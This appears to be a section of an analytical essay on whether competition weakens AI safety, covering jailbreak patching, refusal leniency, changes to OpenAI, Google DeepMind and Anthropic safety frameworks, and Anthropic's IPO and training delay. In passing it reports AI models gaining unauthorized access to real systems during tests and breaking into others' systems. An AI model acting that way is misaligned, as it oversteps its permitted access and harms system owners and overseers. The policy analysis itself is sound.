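| What happened | Patches mostly came faster with more rivals, but more slowly for browsers | More rivals went with more leniency | Promises weakened as rivals faded, for disputed reasons |

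*Buyer-protecting safety* should improve with competition when customers can compare how providers handle the same problem. Suppose a researcher publishes a message that tricks four providers' models into revealing customer records. A shop can try the message on each model every morning and see which provider blocks it first. If AI resembles the software that Arora and colleagues studied, a provider should block such an attack faster when it also works on rivals' models, and faster once it has been published. If neither condition made providers respond faster, that would count against the prediction.

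The shop can't run a similar test of what a provider does with its data. The closest cases are Facebook's tracking and the hidden software on Lenovo's laptops. They suggest we should expect generous promises while providers compete for customers, and less reliable ones if a single provider becomes hard to leave. AI customers can leave more easily than Facebook's users could, since a shop can change its chatbot without persuading others to switch too.

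*Buyer-restricting safety* should loosen as switching gets easier. If providers behave like the garages, they will relax refusals most for the customers who can leave most easily, just as garages became more lenient with ordinary cars but not with luxury ones. Researchers could test this by sending the same borderline questions to a model through a marketplace such as OpenRouter and through an office program that a company has already installed for all its staff. If competition is the cause, the marketplace version should become permissive sooner. New providers should also be more permissive than established ones, but perhaps only in crowded markets.

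The effect of commoditization on *third-party safety* probably depends on whether customers notice the safeguards. If the safeguards work by refusing requests, they are likely to weaken like any other restriction, starting with refusals of borderline requests, which many harmless customers make. Narrow refusals of clearly dangerous requests are likely to survive, because they lose providers very little business.

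None of the three cases involves a measure that protects people other than the customer without the customer noticing, such as leaving dangerous virology papers out of a model's training data. Competition should have little direct effect on such a measure as long as it stays cheap, but a provider with thin margins could drop an expensive one without losing customers.

A rule could change these predictions, as the stricter test for newer cars did. Without one, competition may make strict providers rarer, as it seems to have done with the strictest garages in New York.

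## What AI companies did with their safety commitments as rivals caught up

Several AI companies publish rules for themselves in documents called safety frameworks. A framework sets out which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Companies have rewritten these frameworks several times as rivals caught up.

A weakened safety promise doesn't prove that the market forced the change. The company may want to be the first to build much more powerful AI, a government may have pressed it, or it may have changed its mind about the risk. Each explanation predicts somewhat different changes to the promise.

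| Explanation | What the company would probably change | What would probably come first |
|---|---|---|
| Commodity pressure | Safeguards that add to costs or annoy customers | Price cuts or lost customers |
| The race to the frontier | Promises to pause or slow research | A rival drawing level |
| Government pressure | Whatever the government objects to | A threat or an order |
| Changed beliefs | Safeguards against a particular risk, in either direction | New test results or incidents |

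The explanations overlap, because a company whose customers can easily leave also has more reason to fear falling behind.

### Safeguards that depend on a rival's

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers risks of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote that it could lower the safeguards it requires against one of these risks if another company released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promised to announce the change and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

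OpenAI's reason was that such a release would "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". This is the same as the argument about local models. Suppose the rival's model is just as good, and half of the people OpenAI blocks give up instead of switching to it. If OpenAI then weakened its safeguards from blocking 90 of every 100 attacks to blocking 50, another 20 would go ahead, because half of the 40 attackers no longer blocked would otherwise have given up. To judge whether a change is harmless, OpenAI would need to know how many people give up, which nobody has measured.

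The clause drew criticism at the time (Fortune, 2025). If every company adopted it, it couldn't start a race to the bottom by itself, because no company could use it to justify weaker safeguards than those of the least careful company. But once one company had weak safeguards, the clause would let all the others weaken theirs to nearly the same level.

The situation OpenAI described may already have arisen for hacking. One of its thresholds is a model that can automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 comes at least close to this, since it turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits. OpenAI promised to announce any change, so outsiders should be able to tell if it uses the clause and could then check which safeguards it loosened. Loosening only the hacking safeguards would fit the reason OpenAI gave, but commodity pressure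 would be a better explanation if it also loosened other filters that customers complain about.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains a similar condition. When Google decides whether a model's risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do and how well protected they are. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". This condition is looser than OpenAI's because it doesn't require Google to stay more protective than its rivals. Google explains the condition by saying that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant companies adopt them.

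Google doesn't list rivals' safeguards among the things it considers before deploying models that could greatly speed up AI research. That makes sense, because although people can get around Google's safeguards against misuse by switching to a rival's model, a rival's dangerous research system doesn't make Google's own any safer. Google does compare itself with rivals when it decides how well to protect these models from theft.

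Google also strengthened part of its framework as rivals caught up. The April 2026 version raised the company's security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the new version an improvement but noted that it still relied on Google's internal judgment, with limited outside accountability.

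### Anthropic stops promising to pause alone

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026.

Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation hadn't yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

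The company kept some promises that don't depend on its rivals. It said it would maintain or improve its filters against help with biological and chemical weapons, and publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also set public safety goals, which it described as "not hard commitments". Its other promises now depend on what competitors do:

| Situation | What Anthropic promised |
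|---|---|
| It clearly leads with a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

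"Highly capable" here means roughly that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

Commoditization weakens the first two promises. The first lapses when rivals catch up, because Anthropic no longer has a clear lead. The second then applies only if every competitor with a highly capable model has strong safeguards, which is less likely in a crowded market. If each competitor independently had an 80% chance of meeting that standard, the chance that all of them did would be 51% with three competitors and 26% with six. If many developers had similar models and one was careless, neither promise would require Anthropic to pause.

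The old promise may have been weaker than it looked. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the change, Karnofsky (2026) noted that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically said it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. But he accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself. In the race models discussed earlier, one company's restraint slows its rivals only if they believe it will last. A promise that Anthropic could revise gave rivals little reason to believe that. Anthropic had also published three further revisions to the new version by the end of May.

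In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf says Anthropic is dropping a "veneer of safety" that it used to market itself. She also thinks its policies always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the ordinary errors chatbots already make. But a promise to pause was an odd choice if safety was mainly marketing, because customers gain little from it and may have to wait longer for a better model.

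Commodity pressure in the narrow sense doesn't explain the February change very well. Anthropic's sales were growing quickly, and a promise to pause adds nothing to the cost of answering a customer's request. Government pressure is also a poor explanation. Anthropic was in a dispute that month with the Pentagon, which wanted fewer limits on surveillance and weapons, but Anthropic kept those limits. If it had mainly been trying to please a large customer, it would have relaxed them first.

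The race to the frontier fits better, since Anthropic gave up the promise that could have made it fall behind. But Anthropic may also have sincerely concluded that pausing alone would make the world less safe, though this conclusion also suits a company that wants to keep going. The best test would come if all of its serious competitors adopted strong safeguards, which would meet the conditions for a delay. If Anthropic then delayed a model to match them, its stated reason would look much more convincing.

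Anthropic later attached the same condition to a broader slowdown. Anthropic's Jack Clark co-wrote a report in 2026 stating that the company would pause only if its leading competitors verifiably did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

Companies have also loosened their frameworks without mentioning rivals. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the maximum time between certain tests from three months to six, explaining that frequent testing had crowded out more thorough work. In May 2025, it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by one of its security standards because it thought such insiders barely affected the risks in question. OpenAI's 2025 framework stopped covering persuasion, which OpenAI said it would handle through other policies. These changes may have been sensible, but they could also have saved time or money,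 so the companies' stated reasons don't rule out competitive pressure.

### Calvin's criticisms and Amodei's list

In October 2026, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticized Anthropic over a draft bill it had shared with Congress and asked what kind of company it was. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes Calvin's nine criticisms and Dario Amodei's reply.

Four of the criticisms were about Anthropic's expansion. The company had set up a team to design its own chips, made deals for $500 billion of computing power, and spent heavily on using AI to speed up AI research. Calvin also noted that Claude now led 26% of AI development tasks. Amodei called all this ordinary business and said it predated his call for the industry to slow down.

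Two of Calvin's objections were about safety commitments. One was to the February policy, and the other was to a separate, weaker framework that Anthropic had created to comply with the law. He said the framework had no binding rules on how the company used models internally. Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility.

The last three were about politics. Anthropic had told Congress that a misconfiguration best explained incidents in which Claude broke into other people's systems, then partly backed away from that explanation. It had also said that "you can't do safety from second place". Calvin thought Anthropic's draft bill would override important state laws and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled these better.

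The criticism of the legal framework applies more widely. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves the same purpose, and the company still uses its Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks. California can punish a company for breaking the promises in its official plan, so a promise in a separate, voluntary document presumably carries less legal weight. That makes the promise easier to weaken, but it may also make companies willing to promise more than the law requires.

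Amodei answered with his own list of things Anthropic had done in the past year that were "very costly to us commercially" and good for safety. He conceded that people could suggest an ulterior motive for every item. The table gives the main items and one possible motive for each.

| What Anthropic did | Whom it mainly protects | What else it could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Put strict biology filters on its models | The public | Avoid blame for an attack |
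| Delayed Mythos | People whose software it could attack | Save scarce computing power |
| Supported California's SB 53 | The public | Hold rivals to similar rules |
| Refused the Pentagon's terms | People exposed to surveillance or autonomous weapons | Keep employees who support those limits |
| Supported export controls and didn't sell to companies based in China | People threatened by military or repressive uses | Slow Chinese competitors |
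| Contributed 5% in stock to a public benefit fund | Whoever the fund helps | Win goodwill before its share sale |

Mowshowitz agrees that these acts were costly and doesn't see them as schemes. But he thinks that in several cases Anthropic had to act as it did for other legitimate reasons, which the public sometimes couldn't see.

Neither side of the argument about commoditization explains this list well. If competition made it unaffordable to protect people who aren't customers, Anthropic shouldn't have been able to do so much of it. But if safety attracted enough customers to pay for itself, these acts wouldn't have been so costly. They are consistent with a company that earns a premium for its models' capability and spends part of it on protecting outsiders. It's unclear whether Anthropic would keep spending this way if the premium shrank. One test would be whether it keeps the biology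 filters if it falls behind its rivals for a year.

Changed beliefs may best explain those filters. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen worrying results in trials of how much its models helped people with biology, and had blocked possible attempts to use the models for biological weapons. If so, the filters should be strictest for the tasks where the trials found the most danger, regardless of which tasks customers complain about.

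The delay to Mythos is harder to explain. Commodity pressure would have favored a quick release, especially since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similar jump in hacking ability the same month, and Anthropic did lose business by waiting. But a company without enough chips to serve a large new model to everyone has less to lose by holding it back. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since acknowledged that it once underestimated its need for computing power. Knowing whether wider access followed better safeguards or new chips would help explain the delay.

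Amodei told Calvin that a race to the top works much better when the company leading it is at the frontier. There is some evidence that rivals copy Anthropic. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that its new reports on models' capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's. Such reports cost little compared with delaying a model, and they don't restrict customers. Rivals may be slower to copy more expensive safety measures. They can also copy a loosened rule. Calvin described Anthropic as the first company with a separate legal framework, and OpenAI now has one too.

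### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public. The law requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

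In the filing, Anthropic also describes how safety could conflict with competition. According to Mills, the company said its success depended largely on developing the best frontier models, but acknowledged that their capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the corresponding safety measures. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its safeguards against misuse "are incomplete" and that people have already got around them. Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests, though it said it had found no evidence that they were pursuing goals of their own.

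Liability may not be able to replace safety commitments. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, which is a problem for proposals to make AI companies insure themselves against the harm they could cause.

Journalists found these warnings extraordinary, but Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. The journalists were probably comparing the warnings with those of other companies selling shares, which are much milder, while Mowshowitz was probably comparing them with what Amodei and his colleagues have said elsewhere, which is stronger.

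Mowshowitz also concluded from the filing that Anthropic wouldn't slow frontier development on its own. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but thought the other measures Amodei had called for needed to apply across the industry. The filing repeats the February argument, this time for prospective investors.

Other parts of the filing do suggest commercial pressure, including huge computing commitments that customers haven't matched with commitments of their own. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to customers' dislike of several Opus models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions problems with data retention on Fable, a reminder that customers do care about safety when their own data is involved.

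A shortage of cash isn't forcing Anthropic to cut safety work. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, out of $141 billion raised. In principle, shareholders can't force cuts either. The founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company will generally choose most of the board. Mowshowitz cautions that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A falling share price could still influence the founders and employees, since Anthropic may need to raise more money for computing power and competes for researchers who are partly paid in stock.

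If Anthropic weakens its safeguards after the sale, researchers should look at what happened just before the change. A fall in sales or the share price would suggest commercial pressure, while a rival's new model would suggest pressure from the race between AI companies.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the statement mainly criticized Anthropic for warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the February policy. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

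The signers included both safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, so they presumably didn't all want the same thing from Anthropic. Amodei had addressed many of the same issues the month before, when he argued in his reply to Calvin that Anthropic can raise the industry's standards much more effectively from the frontier. The signers could respond that this argument would justify almost any amount of racing.

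According to the statement, the cause was the race, not price competition, and the evidence from February supports that. The statement also provides a small test of whether a reputation for safety wins customers. If it does, Anthropic should lose more sales among customers who heard about the statement than among those who didn't. Prospective employees may react more strongly than customers because they are more likely to have read it.

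### The six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic would use the time to improve its security and its models' alignment, which is how reliably they do what people intend. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities.

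Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had told investors that most such measures had to apply to the whole industry. The delay suggests it was willing to do at least a little alone.

A six-week delay could be expensive for Anthropic, whose revenue in the third quarter was about $1.3 billion a week. If its next model would increase sales by 5% and arrives six weeks late, the company would lose about $390 million in sales, more than twice what it expected to lose each year from its Defense Department contracts. The loss would be smaller if Anthropic made up time later in training, or if it could use the computers reserved for pretraining to serve paying customers in the meantime. The latter is plausible because the company had recently been buying extra capacity at short notice.

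Anthropic's six-week training delay seems to have little direct effect on the pace of AI. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which supports Anthropic's argument that a pause by one company achieves little. But the estimate covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive. The benefit could be much larger if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model harder to steal or more reliable.

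Changed beliefs could explain why Anthropic delayed its own model, while commodity pressure and the race to the frontier do not. Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September, before the statement and the public filing, and he said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic may also have been concerned about its reputation, as the announcement came 12 days after the statement and shortly before a share sale. Fear of the government could have contributed too, since officials had forced the company to withdraw two models in June.

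Internal records could help distinguish between these explanations. If Anthropic had decided on the delay before November 18, the statement didn't cause it. If it had concluded that it clearly led its competitors, the delay might follow from the promise it made in February. If the reserved computers were used in December to answer customers' requests, Anthropic gave up much less by delaying than it appeared to. When training starts, Anthropic could also show which security and alignment improvements it had been waiting for, and whether it would have waited longer if they hadn't been ready in January.
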